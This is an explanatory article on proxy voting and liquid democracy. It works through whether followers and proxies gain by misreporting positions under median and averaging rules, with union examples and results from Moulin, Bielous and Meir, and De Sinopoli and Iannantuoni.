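# Proxy voting and liquid democracy: the strategic incentives of voters and their proxies

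## How a delegated vote is counted

In proxy voting, some members of a group vote directly, and the others, called followers, each delegate their vote to one of these voters. A voter who receives delegated votes is called a proxy, and the proxy's vote also carries the weight of their followers' votes. Shareholders of large companies have long used proxies, and designers of online voting systems have adopted the idea because few people take part in most online polls. Liquid democracy is a form of proxy voting in which a proxy may pass the votes they receive to another proxy.

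Much of the theory assumes that followers delegate to the proxy whose views are closest to their own. Under this assumption, whether a follower or a proxy can gain by misrepresenting their views depends on how the group turns delegated votes into a decision and on what the people involved want from it.

### Origins

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the basic scheme in the last chapter of *Toward a Mathematics of Politics* (1967). Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, describes it as a legislature in which each voter chooses a representative, and each representative casts one vote for every voter who chose them. Voters could also represent themselves, watching the proceedings by broadcast and voting "by wire". A representative's pay and speaking time would rise with the number of votes held. Green-Armytage regards this as proportional representation taken to its logical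 conclusion, since each representative's power exactly matches their number of supporters.

Two years later the economist James C. Miller proposed removing the fixed term of office. In *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, Miller (1969) wanted citizens to approve all legislation. They could vote in person on some issues, delegate their vote on others, and change or withdraw their proxy at any time. Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, quotes Miller's reply to the worry that instant recall would make representatives timid. Miller thought it would free them, because representatives who changed their minds on policy could lose their old supporters and gather new ones who shared the new view. Miller was thinking of conscientious changes of mind, but a representative could use the same freedom to announce a view they did not hold.

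In *Delegative Democracy*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2002) proposed an organisation built on individually chosen transfers of votes. Behrens thinks Ford may have been the first to let delegates pass on the votes they had received. In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos consider Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) a partial forerunner, because he suggested in 1884 that candidates for parliament might transfer their votes to other candidates. The term "liquid democracy" took on its present meaning only around 2009. Passing votes on creates chains of delegation and sometimes cycles. Neither arises in the definitions and results below, where each vote moves only once.

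Tullock and Miller let voters choose any representative. Later mathematical models added the assumption that voters would choose the one whose position was nearest their own.

### Positions, preferences and counting rules

In the simplest models, the group picks a point on a line. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a union choosing its pension policy, where each member favours some level of saving on a scale from 0 to 10. A person's position, or peak, is the outcome they like best.

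A person's peak alone does not determine how they compare two other outcomes, so the models add assumptions. Preferences are single-peaked if, on each side of the peak, a person likes an outcome less the farther it is from the peak. A member whose peak is 5 then prefers 6 to 7, and 4 to 3. Single-peakedness does not determine whether that member prefers 4 or 7, because they are on opposite sides of the peak. Preferences are symmetric if only distance from the peak matters. If they are symmetric, the member prefers 4, which is one step away, to 7, which is two. Symmetry is a strong assumption, because a member on a tight household budget might mind saving two points too much far more than saving two points too little.

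Bielous and Meir (2023), in *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, assume that followers have symmetric preferences but require only that proxies' preferences be single-peaked. They do this for consistency, since a follower who cares only about distance will see the nearest proxy as the best match, while a follower with asymmetric preferences might feel better represented by a more distant proxy on the side they dislike less.

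Under the nearest-proxy rule, which Bielous and Meir call Tullock delegation, each follower's vote goes to the proxy whose declared position is closest. Followers can respond only to the position a proxy declares, and the proxy casts all the votes at that position. A proxy's weight is the number of votes the proxy casts, which is one plus the number of followers. Cohensius and colleagues model a population so large that they treat it as continuous, and they define a proxy's weight as the share of the population that delegates to that proxy. The proxy's own vote is too small to count in their model, though it can decide the result in a committee of seven.

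Two rules for combining the weighted votes recur in this literature. The median rule lists each proxy's position as many times as the proxy's weight, in order along the line, and takes the middle entry. Put formally, the winning position is one for which the proxies below it hold at most half of the total weight, and so do the proxies above it. The averaging rule multiplies each proxy's position by that proxy's share of the votes and adds up the results. With positions s₁, …, sₘ and weights w₁, …, wₘ, the outcome is

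(w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ).

Suppose the union has seven members. The members at positions 1, 5 and 9 act as proxies, and those at 2, 4, 6 and 8 are followers. Each follower is one step from the nearest proxy and at least three steps from any other.

| Proxy's position | Positions of followers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |

The median rule puts the seven votes in the order 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 and selects the fourth, which is 5. The averaging rule gives (2 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 9) / 7 = 35/7, which is also 5. Both results would have been the same if all seven members had voted in person. The two rules agree here because the positions are balanced around the centre, but they respond very differently when someone misreports their position.

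### Strategyproofness and the median

A voting rule is strategyproof if no one ever gets a better outcome by misstating their position. A manipulation is a false position, or a choice of proxy other than the nearest, that gives the person an outcome they prefer while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. For a follower, the two kinds of manipulation are equivalent, because a false position only changes which proxy receives the vote.

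Strategyproof rules are rare in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if voters may rank the outcomes in any order, any voting rule that selects a single winner from three or more possible outcomes without using chance is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation by some voter in some situation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s.

Single-peaked preferences on a line rule out many of those orders, which is why the theorem does not apply to them. If the possible outcomes are 1, 5 and 9, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks 5 last, so only four of the six conceivable rankings can occur. The economist Duncan Black studied this case in 1948. Vlek's *Duncan Black* states his theorem that if all members of a committee have single-peaked preferences, the committee will adopt the median motion. The median voter and everyone to the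 left prefer the median to any proposal on its right, and together they are a majority. The same holds in reverse for any proposal on its left. An outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner, and there can be at most one.

*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) also credits Black with showing that the median of the declared peaks is strategyproof. Suppose for now that all seven union members vote in person. The member at 6 would like an outcome a little above 5. Declaring 10 leaves the median at 5, because this member was already above it and still is. Declaring 3 moves the median down to 4, farther from 6. By misreporting, a member on either side of the median can only move it away from their own peak, and the member at the median already has their favourite outcome. Cohensius and colleagues note that no group of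 voters can gain by agreeing to misreport together either.

Averaging does not protect against exaggeration. If the same member declares 10 instead of 6, the average rises from 5 to 39/7, or about 5.57, which is closer to the member's true position of 6. Every declaration affects the average, so nearly everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, asked which other rules share the median's immunity. Moulin considered rules that use only the voters' reported peaks, treat all voters alike, and never choose an outcome when everyone would prefer another. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a median of the voters' ballots and some fixed ballots that the rule adds. With seven voters and six fixed ballots, placing three fixed ballots at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, while placing all six at the bottom gives the lowest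 position that any voter declared. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on the line, including a scale of whole numbers.

Moulin's theorem concerns people who vote in person, and extending it to delegated votes requires further argument. A proxy's declared position enters the count and also determines who follows that proxy, so a false declaration can change every proxy's weight at once. A follower's declared position affects the count only by determining which proxy receives the follower's vote. As followers' positions change, the outcome therefore jumps from one proxy's position to another's, whereas an ordinary median would move continuously. Such jumps do not always make a rule manipulable. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*,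 found that more rules are strategyproof when preferences are symmetric as well as single-peaked than when they are only single-peaked, and that the additional rules are medians with certain kinds of jumps. More rules qualify because voters with symmetric preferences have fewer possible reasons to lie.

### The proxy nearest the true median

The true median is the middle position of all voters, proxies and followers together. It is the outcome the median rule would give if everyone voted in person. Cohensius and colleagues proved that if followers delegate to the nearest proxy, the winning position under the median rule is that of the proxy nearest the true median. Bielous and Meir restate this result for a finite number of voters, identifying the winner as the median voter's own proxy.

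The proof uses only the order of people along the line. It assumes that the number of voters is odd, so that one of them stands in the middle, and that the same rule settles ties for everyone. J is the median voter's proxy.

1. The dividing line between the followers of two neighbouring proxies lies halfway between them. Each proxy therefore collects followers from one unbroken stretch of the line, and a person farther to the right never delegates to a proxy farther to the left.
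2. It follows that the median voter and everyone to the right of the median voter have either J or a proxy to the right of J. These people are more than half of all voters, so the proxies to the left of J hold less than half of the weight.
3. By the same argument from the other side, the proxies to the right of J also hold less than half.
4. The middle vote can then belong to neither group, and J casts it.

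In the union example, the median voter, at 5, is a proxy and wins. The lemma matters more when the proxies are unrepresentative of the members. Suppose the same seven members had those at 6, 8 and 9 as proxies instead. If only these three voted, with one vote each, the median would be 8. With delegation, the members at 1, 2, 4 and 5 all give their votes to the proxy at 6, who then casts five of the seven votes. The outcome is 6, the proxy position closest to the true median of 5.

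In general, delegation never moves the outcome farther from the true median, because the unweighted median of the proxies is always some proxy's position, and the delegated median is the position of the proxy closest to the true median. Cohensius and colleagues also studied how much delegation helps when n proxies are drawn at random from the population. Without delegation, the expected squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. With delegation, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², which they proved for populations spread symmetrically around their median and conjectured for all others. For 100 proxies from a population spread evenly between −1 and 1, their formulas give an error of about 0.01 without delegation and less than 0.0004 with it.

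The lemma has no counterpart for averaging. Suppose two proxies are at 0 and 10 and three followers are at 4. The average of all five positions is 4.4, and the two proxies voting alone would produce 5. With delegation, all three followers choose the proxy at 0, though none of them wants an outcome near 0. That proxy then holds four of the five votes, and the outcome falls to 2. Cohensius and colleagues find that delegation improves the average in expectation when the proxies are a random sample, but it can make the average worse for a particular set of proxies.

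Besides closeness to the true median, another measure of a good outcome is social cost, the sum of everyone's distances from the chosen point. When all voters take part in person, the median minimises this sum, so it is best by both measures. Bielous and Meir point out that under delegation, the outcome closer to the median can have the higher social cost. Suppose proxies stand at 0 and 21 and followers at 9, 10 and 20. The true median is 10, which is slightly nearer to 0, so the proxy at 0 wins with three votes. The five distances from 0 add up to 60, while those from 21 add up to 45.

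An earlier result pointed in the same direction as the lemma. Green-Armytage reports that Dan Alger showed in 2006, in a simple model with the representatives' positions fixed, that proxy voting brings the legislative outcome as close as possible to the median voter. Alger also argued that voters have no reason to vote strategically if they only want their favourite candidate to represent them. This argument does not cover voters who care about the decision itself and would accept a representative they like less to get a better decision, nor does it cover how representatives might choose their positions.

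The lemma makes both omissions easier to study. Under the median rule, a false declaration can change the outcome only by moving the median of the declared positions or by changing which proxy is nearest to it. A follower's declaration can only move the median, and Bielous and Meir proved that followers never gain from doing so. Proxies can also announce a position closer to the median than their own.

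## Why following the nearest proxy is best under the median rule

Under the median rule, a follower with symmetric preferences never gets a better outcome by delegating to anyone other than the nearest proxy, whatever everyone else does. Bielous and Meir (2022) proved in *Proxy Manipulation for Better Outcomes* that this choice is a dominant strategy, taking up a question that Cohensius and colleagues had left open. Followers therefore don't need polls or guesses about how others will delegate. Bielous and Meir note that people may delegate to avoid the effort of working out and announcing an exact position. A rule that required followers to forecast the count would take away much of that benefit.

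In the union example, the proxies are at 1, 5 and 9, and the outcome is 5. The follower at 6 would like slightly more saving and might consider switching from the proxy at 5 to the one at 9.

| Proxy chosen by the follower at 6 | The seven votes in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (nearest) | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 9, 9 | 5 |

Switching to 9 achieves nothing, because the fourth vote is still 5. No other follower in this union can change the outcome alone either.

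A switch can matter when the count is closer. Suppose the follower at 2 had delegated to the proxy at 9 by mistake. If the follower at 6 stays with the proxy at 5, the outcome is still 5. If the follower at 6 switches to the proxy at 9 as well, the votes become 1, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9 and the outcome rises to 9. The follower at 6 wanted a slightly higher outcome, but the only available change puts it three steps from 6 instead of one.

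### The proof

Bielous and Meir's proof relies on the lemma that the winner is the proxy nearest the median of all declared positions. Let m be that median when the follower is truthful, and let p be the follower's true position. If p equals m, the winner is the proxy nearest the follower, so the follower already gets the best available outcome. Otherwise, suppose p is to the right of m; the argument for the left is symmetric.

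Suppose that the proxy at a wins when the follower is truthful, and that a false declaration makes the proxy at b win instead. The lemma implies that the declaration moved the median. A follower to the right of the median can move it only by declaring a position to the left of it, which moves the median left. The new winner is therefore to the left of the old one, so b < a. That leaves three possible arrangements.

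1. Both proxies are to the left of the follower, or the old winner is exactly at p (b < a ≤ p). The new outcome is farther from the follower's peak on the same side, so single-peakedness makes it worse.
2. Both proxies are to the right of the follower, or the new winner is exactly at p (p ≤ b < a). The median m is to the left of all of them, so b is closer to m than a is. But then the proxy at a could not have won the truthful count, and this arrangement is impossible.
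3. The follower is between the two proxies (b < p < a). Since a won the truthful count, it is at least as close to m as b is, which also means that b must be to the left of m. The follower is to the right of m, and so is closer to a and farther from b than m is. In symbols, a − p < a − m ≤ m − b < p − b. The old winner is closer to the follower, and symmetry makes it the better outcome.

In no arrangement does the follower gain. Symmetry is needed only when the follower is between the two proxies.

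### A derivation from Moulin's theorem

A shorter argument, separate from Bielous and Meir's, reaches the same conclusion and extends it. It uses a list with one entry per voter. Each follower's entry is the position of their proxy, and each proxy's entry is the proxy's own position. In the union, the list is 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, and the median rule takes its middle entry. The weighted median of the proxies is therefore the ordinary median of this list, and each follower controls one entry.

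Choosing a proxy is thus like naming a peak in an ordinary median vote, except that followers can only name the proxies' positions. A follower's preferences over those positions are still single-peaked, since removing some outcomes from a line does not change how the follower ranks the rest. The median is strategyproof for such preferences by Moulin's theorem, which Weymark confirmed also holds on a finite set of points. A follower's best choice is therefore the proxy whose position they like most, which is the nearest proxy if their preferences are symmetric.

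De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2001), in *A Spatial Voting Model where Proportional Rule Leads to Two-Party Equilibria*, made the same point in a footnote. Their voters choose among parties with fixed positions, just as followers choose among proxies. If the policy is the median, they wrote, sincere voting is a dominant strategy because every vote except the median one has a purely "directional" effect. A vote for a party slightly to the right of the outcome has the same effect as a vote for the party farthest to the right. Their main result concerns averaging, where a party's distance from the outcome also matters.

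A follower exactly halfway between two proxies can safely choose either one. Weymark notes that when the available outcomes have gaps between them, a single-peaked preference can have two best outcomes but never more. If the number of voters is even, the list has two middle entries. Always taking the lower one is equivalent to taking the median with one extra fixed ballot at the bottom of the scale, which is one of the rules Moulin showed to be strategyproof.

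### Groups of followers and unequal votes

Bielous and Meir's theorem covers one follower at a time, but followers cannot gain by coordinating either, because any joint switch away from their favourite proxies that changes the outcome leaves at least one of them worse off. Suppose every member of a group starts with their favourite proxy, and the group then changes its delegations so that the outcome rises. The median of the list of entries can rise only if at least one member moves an entry from the old outcome or below it to somewhere above it. That member's favourite proxy was at or below the old outcome, so the rise takes the result farther from what they want. The same reasoning applies to a fall.

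In the union, the follower at 8 would like the proxy at 9 to win. Two of the followers at 2, 4 and 6 would have to back it too, and all three are closer to 5 than to 9. The follower at 8 could still pay them to switch, but the theory leaves this out because it assumes that people care only about the outcome.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda, citing Barberà and colleagues, report that when preferences are symmetric as well as single-peaked, every strategyproof rule resists manipulation by groups in this way.

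The argument does not require everyone to have the same number of votes to delegate. This matters for companies, where a shareholder with 1,000 shares hands a proxy 1,000 votes. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes a wider class of median rules, also due to Moulin, in which the identities of the voters may matter. A rule in this class assigns a fixed ballot to each possible group of voters. For shareholders, assign the lowest point on the scale to every group that holds a majority of the shares and the highest point to every other group. If rᵢ is the position of shareholder i's proxy, the outcome is then

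the smallest value, over all groups S holding a majority of shares, of the largest rᵢ in S.

The weighted median is the lowest position at which the votes at or below it form a majority of the shares. Every rule in the class is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, so a large shareholder who delegates a whole block of votes does best by giving it to their favourite proxy.

### What each condition does

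Both arguments concern a single decision, and the advice to choose the nearest proxy depends on seven conditions.

| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| The outcomes lie on one line | Every vote is on one side of the outcome or the other, or exactly at it |
| Followers' preferences are single-peaked | Pushing the outcome farther away on the same side always makes it worse |
| Followers' preferences are symmetric | The nearest proxy is also the one the follower likes most |
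| The proxies' positions are fixed | Changing proxy affects the count and nothing else |
| Followers know these positions | Followers can tell which proxy is nearest |
| Proxies vote as they declared | The vote is counted where the follower meant to place it |
| The group uses the median rule | A vote's distance from the outcome does not matter |

Without single-peaked preferences, a follower can gain by delegating to a proxy other than their favourite. For example, a union member might think a pension scheme is worth having only if it is generous. This member likes 9 best, then 1, and likes 5 least because it costs money without providing a decent pension. If the other four votes are 1, 1, 5 and 9, delegating to the proxy at 9 makes the outcome 5, the member's worst. Delegating to the proxy at 1 makes it 1, which the member prefers.

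This manipulation requires knowledge of the other votes. If they were 1, 5, 9 and 9 instead, delegating to the proxy at 9 would give the member their favourite outcome, and switching to the proxy at 1 would lower the outcome to 5. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) compares median rules by how much information a voter needs to manipulate them safely when preferences need not be single-peaked. A voter cannot gain by manipulating these rules if preferences are single-peaked, even with complete information about the other voters.

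The condition that proxies' positions are fixed excludes another kind of influence. If followers can change proxy at any time, as in Miller's scheme, a follower might leave the nearest proxy for a while as a warning, hoping that the proxy will change position to win the vote back. This might work even under the median rule, because the follower is trying to change the proxy's future position rather than the present count.

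Following the nearest proxy may not be best if one of the remaining conditions fails. A proxy who votes on several issues may be nearest to a follower overall but far away on one of them. Proxies may also have reasons to declare a false position. If the rule averages positions instead of taking the median, a more distant proxy can pull the outcome closer to the follower.

### Followers with asymmetric preferences

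Symmetry is the easiest condition to replace. Suppose the three voters are proxies at −1 and 1.5 and a follower at 0. The nearest proxy is at −1, which then has two of the three votes and wins. But if the follower minds errors to the left twice as much as errors to the right, an outcome of −1 gives the follower a loss of 2, while an outcome of 1.5 gives a loss of only 1.5. If the follower falsely declares a position of 0.5, the nearest-proxy rule gives the vote to the proxy at 1.5, who wins, and the follower is better off than after declaring 0.

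Massó and Moreno de Barreda give a similar example with a single voter. The outcome can be only 1/4 or 3/4, and the rule chooses whichever is closer to the voter's declared peak. A voter with a peak of 3/8 who prefers 3/4 to 1/4 gains by declaring 7/8. If preferences are symmetric, though, the same rule is strategyproof. They were motivated by practical cases, such as a thermostat with only certain settings or a public building that can stand only on certain sites. Proxies' positions restrict the outcome in the same way because, by the lemma, the delegated median is the proxy position nearest to the median of everyone's declared positions.

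They also show that such a rule must switch from one outcome to the next exactly halfway between them. If a voting platform favoured proxies who already had many followers by assigning them some people who were slightly closer to another proxy, followers near the boundary could gain by misstating their position, even if their preferences were symmetric.

The problem in the three-voter example disappears if the follower can name a proxy directly. The follower can then honestly choose the proxy at 1.5, the one they like best, and by the argument from Moulin's theorem no other choice can give them a better outcome. Asking followers to name a proxy, rather than calculating the nearest one from their stated position, therefore removes the reason that people with asymmetric preferences have to lie.

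### Being represented and getting the best decision

Alger (2006) argues in *Voting by proxy* that voters have no reason to vote strategically, but the argument assumes that voters have a different goal, which is to be represented by their favourite candidate. According to Green-Armytage, it also assumes that no candidate has to withdraw. Alger also found that letting each voter select a proxy from a given set of legislators maximises how well the legislature represents the voters.

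With that assumption, the claim follows almost directly from the design, since voters get whichever representative they name. Even a candidate with few supporters takes a seat and casts their votes. Voters have no such assurance in elections where only the candidate with the most votes wins. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni quote the political scientist Maurice Duverger, who explained in 1954 that supporters of a third party come to see their votes as wasted and switch to the less bad of the two larger parties.

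Alger's claim does not depend on how the legislature turns votes into decisions, so it would also hold under averaging. Bielous and Meir's theorem requires the median rule and applies to voters who care only about the decision. When its conditions hold, a follower would choose the same proxy whether they wanted good representation or a better decision.

Requiring proxies to receive a minimum number of votes to take a seat could undermine both results. If votes for a proxy who missed the minimum were not counted, followers would have to estimate that proxy's chances before delegating, as supporters of small parties do now.

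### When followers misjudge the proxies

In practice, followers have to judge proxies by their past votes, speeches and writings, or by the recommendations of friends. Green-Armytage models the mistakes that can result. The full model covers votes on several issues, but a single issue is enough to show how it works.

Let xᵢ be voter i's true position, which reflects the voter's values and interests. A voter who does not fully understand an issue may not express them accurately. In Green-Armytage's example of tax reform, a voter may be clear about how to weigh equality against total wealth but know too little about the tax code to tell which proposal strikes that balance. If voter i votes directly, the vote is xᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the voter's error.

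If the voter delegates to proxy j, the vote is xⱼ + eⱼ. It differs from the voter's true position because the proxy has different values and may also make an error. The voter's estimate of xⱼ is xⱼ + uᵢⱼ, where uᵢⱼ is the error in judging the proxy. Green-Armytage calls the squared distance between the vote cast and the voter's true position the expressive loss, and assumes that each voter tries to minimize it on average.

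Suppose that the voter's estimate of the proxy's position is right on average and that the errors are unrelated. The expected loss from delegating is then

(apparent distance to the proxy)² + variance of uᵢⱼ + variance of eⱼ,

where the variance is the average squared size of an error that is zero on average. The expected loss from voting directly is the variance of eᵢ. Delegating pays if the proxy understands the issue much better than the voter does and the voter knows the proxy reasonably well.

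A voter can do better with a familiar proxy than with one who seems nearer. Suppose two proxies understand the issue perfectly. One seems to be 1 step away, but the voter knows little about this proxy, so the variance of the estimate is 4 and the expected loss is 1² + 4 = 5. The other seems to be 2 steps away, but the voter knows this proxy well, so the variance is only 0.25 and the expected loss is 2² + 0.25 = 4.25. Choosing the familiar proxy is not manipulation, because the voter is only trying to have their own views expressed accurately.

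Green-Armytage uses the median vote as the outcome but assumes that voters do not act strategically, so the model does not show which proxy would give a follower the best decision. Bielous and Meir prove that the best choice is the proxy who is truly nearest, but a follower who is unsure which proxy that is no longer has a choice that is safe in every case.

The effect of such mistakes on the outcome depends on whether followers make them independently. Green-Armytage expects unrelated errors that average zero to largely cancel out in a large population. Errors that many voters share do not cancel out, so if voters see candidates as farther to the left than they are, they may choose candidates farther to the right, and the decision may shift to the right as well.

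Under the median rule, the outcome can stay the same when followers share a small enough error. Suppose all four followers in the union believe that every proxy is 2.5 points lower than it is. The follower at 2 switches to the proxy at 5, and the follower at 6 switches to the proxy at 9. The votes are now 1, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, and the outcome is still 5. If the error is 4 points, the follower at 4 also switches to the proxy at 9. That proxy then holds four of the seven votes, and the outcome changes from 5 to 9. Placing every proxy 4 points too low has the same effect on delegation as moving every follower 4 points up the scale, which raises the median of the seven positions from 5 to 8.

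Candidates may also cause such errors on purpose. Green-Armytage warns that if a group of representatives persuades many voters that it shares a value it actually opposes, it may enact policies contrary to the majority's values.

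## Why a more distant proxy can be better under averaging and bargaining

If a group averages its proxies' positions instead of taking their median, a follower can often get a better outcome by choosing a more distant proxy. In the union example, the proxies at 1, 5 and 9 start with weights of 2, 3 and 2, so the average is 5. The follower at 6 wants a little more saving than that, and can raise the average to 39/7, or about 5.57, by switching from the proxy at 5 to the one at 9.

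The change is bad for the follower at 4, who can respond by switching from the proxy at 5 to the one at 1.

| Followers' choices | Weight of the proxy at 1 | Weight of the proxy at 5 | Weight of the proxy at 9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the nearest proxy | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The follower at 6 switches to 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5.57 |
| The follower at 4 switches to 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

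The last row is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing only their own choice. If the follower at 2 or 4 left the proxy at 1, the outcome would rise from 5 to at least 5.57. If the follower at 6 or 8 left the proxy at 9, it would fall to 4.43 or lower. In each case, the follower who switched would be worse off.

No other set of choices is stable. Even if all four followers chose the proxy at 1, the average would be 19/7, or about 2.71, so the follower at 2 always wants a lower outcome and does best with the proxy at 1. For the same reason, the follower at 8 always does best with the proxy at 9. Given those two choices, the follower at 4 does best with the proxy at 1 whatever the follower at 6 does, and the follower at 6 does best with the proxy at 9.

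The outcome is the same as at the start, but only because the positions in this example are balanced around 5. The proxy at 5 was the nearest one for two of the four followers, but now has no followers.

### The size of a vote's pull

Moving one vote from one proxy to another changes the average by the distance between the two proxies divided by the number of votes. In the union, moving a vote from the proxy at 5 to the one at 9 always adds 4/7 to the average, however the others vote. If the highest proxy were at 12 instead of 9, moving the vote there from 5 would add 1.

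Under the median rule, a vote's effect depends only on which side of the outcome it falls, so a more distant proxy has no advantage. Under averaging, the farthest proxy on the follower's side moves the outcome most in the follower's direction, which helps the follower unless the outcome ends up too far past the follower's peak. Proxies have the same reason to exaggerate their own positions.

### Why the extreme parties take nearly all the votes

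De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2007) proved that in a large electorate, this incentive leads almost all voters to choose one of the two most extreme parties. In their model of proportional representation, parties act as the proxies and have fixed positions on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone votes for one party, and the policy is the average of the parties' positions, weighted by vote share. Voters' preferences must be single-peaked but need not be symmetric.

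Let L and R be the positions of the leftmost and rightmost parties, n the number of voters and X the outcome. In any equilibrium in which voters do not choose at random,

- every voter at or below X − (R − L)/n votes for the party at L, and
- every voter at or above X + (R − L)/n votes for the party at R.

This holds because moving a single vote to the party at L lowers the outcome by at most (R − L)/n, so a voter whose peak is at least that far below X cannot push the outcome past it. Voting for L therefore brings the outcome closer to the peak than any other vote would, and because preferences are single-peaked, it is the voter's best choice.

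Only voters close to the outcome might choose a party in between. In the union, the theorem doesn't determine the choices of followers within 8/7 of the outcome, so the followers at 4 and 6 needed a separate check. With 7,000 members instead of seven, that distance would be about 0.001.

In a large electorate, the outcome therefore almost exactly separates the supporters of the two extreme parties. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni define the cutpoint, c, as the outcome that results when everyone to its left votes for the leftmost party and everyone to its right votes for the rightmost. If H(c) is the share of voters at or below c, then

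c = L × H(c) + R × (1 − H(c)).

The left side of this equation rises with c and the right side never does, so only one value of c can satisfy it.

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the extreme parties are at 0.2 and 0.9. Then H(c) = c, and the equation becomes c = 0.2c + 0.9(1 − c). Its solution is c = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53, so about 53% of voters support the party at 0.2 and 47% the party at 0.9.

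Adding a third party at 0.5 would change almost nothing. It would be the nearest party for everyone between 0.35 and 0.7, yet hardly anyone would vote for it. A voter at 0.54 would choose the party at 0.9, the farthest of the three. If everyone voted for the nearest party instead, the party at 0.5 would receive 35% of the vote and the outcome would be 0.515. Strategic voting hardly affects the policy here, but it leaves almost no seats for a party that would otherwise have about a third of them.

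For any margin around the cutpoint, however small, every voter outside it votes for the extreme party on their own side once the electorate is large enough. This holds in every equilibrium, including those where some voters randomize between parties, as long as voters' satisfaction changes smoothly with the outcome. A party in the middle can keep a large share of the vote only if many voters have peaks very close to the cutpoint.

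De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni also consider who would stand for election if any citizen could run at a cost. As the cost falls to zero, only the two most extreme citizens stand. More moderate candidates would attract no votes and have no effect on the policy.

### What followers need to know

Followers need to know more under averaging than under the median rule. They have to know which side of the outcome they are on, and the outcome depends on everyone else.

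When voters are not too concentrated in one part of the scale, they can work out the outcome by reasoning about how the others will vote. In the example with parties at 0.2 and 0.9, the outcome can never be below 0.2, so everyone below 0.2 votes for the leftmost party. These votes alone keep the outcome at or below 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76, so everyone above 0.76 votes for the rightmost party. The outcome must then be at least 0.37, so everyone below 0.37 votes for the leftmost party. Repeating these steps lowers the upper limit to 0.64 and raises the lower limit to 0.45, and the two limits eventually converge to 0.53.

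Followers could do this only if they knew how views were distributed and expected the others to reason the same way. A voter at 0.1 or 0.95 needs very little of this reasoning, while one at 0.5 needs several rounds.

*Poisson voting games under proportional rule* (De Sinopoli and Meroni, 2021) studies two-party elections in which voters do not know how many others will vote. The number of voters follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events. Each voter's loss is symmetric around their preferred outcome and grows faster the farther the outcome is from it. There is exactly one equilibrium for every expected number of voters, and the point dividing the two parties' voters always lies between the median voter and the midpoint of the parties' positions.

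Suppose the parties are at 0.2 and 0.9. If the expected number of voters is close to zero, a person who votes will probably be the only one. Their party's position then becomes the policy, so they choose the nearer party, and the dividing point between the two parties' voters is close to the midpoint, 0.55. As the expected number of voters grows, the dividing point approaches the cutpoint of 0.53. Voters between 0.53 and 0.55 are nearer to the party at 0.2 but switch to the party at 0.9 when the electorate is large. If there are more than two parties, only the two most extreme receive votes in the limit, as in the original theorem.

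### When some followers choose the nearest proxy anyway

Many voters may simply support the party they like best. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Iannantuoni (2011), in *The effect of ideology on policy outcomes in proportional representation systems*, mix such voters with strategic ones. In their example, the parties are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and there are 200 voters, with 80 at 0.1, 38 at 0.4, two at 0.44 and 80 at 0.9. Half of the voters at each position are strategic. For comparison, the first row below shows the outcome if no voters were strategic.

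| Electorate | Votes for the party at 0 | Votes for the party at 0.5 | Votes for the party at 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the nearest party | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Half of the voters are strategic | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.45 |
| Everyone is strategic | 118 | 0 | 82 | 0.41 |

The centre party depends on the votes of people who choose the nearest party rather than vote strategically. Their votes also change how strategic voters behave. If everyone else is strategic, a strategic voter at 0.44 supports the party at 1, because the outcome of 0.41 is slightly below their position. When half the electorate votes for the nearest party, the outcome is slightly above 0.44, and the same voter switches to the party at 0.

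The general formula for the cutpoint multiplies the strategic voters' term by their share of the electorate and adds a fixed term for everyone else. In a delegation system, proxies who always vote at their own position contribute this kind of fixed term, and so would followers whom a platform automatically assigned to the nearest proxy.

Strategic voters can only partly offset the votes of people who always choose the nearer party once there are enough of those people. Suppose everyone's peak is 0.49 and the parties are at 0 and 1. If 100 people vote for the nearer party, at 0, then 98 of another 100 strategic voters choose the party at 1 and the outcome is exactly 0.49. If 200 people vote for the nearer party, the outcome is only 1/3 even though all 100 strategic voters choose the party at 1, which is the most each can do to raise it.

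A president with a fixed share of power has a similar effect. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni give an example in which the president's position counts for five sixths of the policy and the average position of the legislature for one sixth. The parties are at 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the legislative election, the party at 0 receives 9% of the vote if it already holds the presidency, 47% if the president comes from the party at 0.5, and 55% if the president comes from the party at 0.6. Its share rises as the president's position moves right because more voters use the legislature to offset the president.

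### Coalitions, leading parties and several issues

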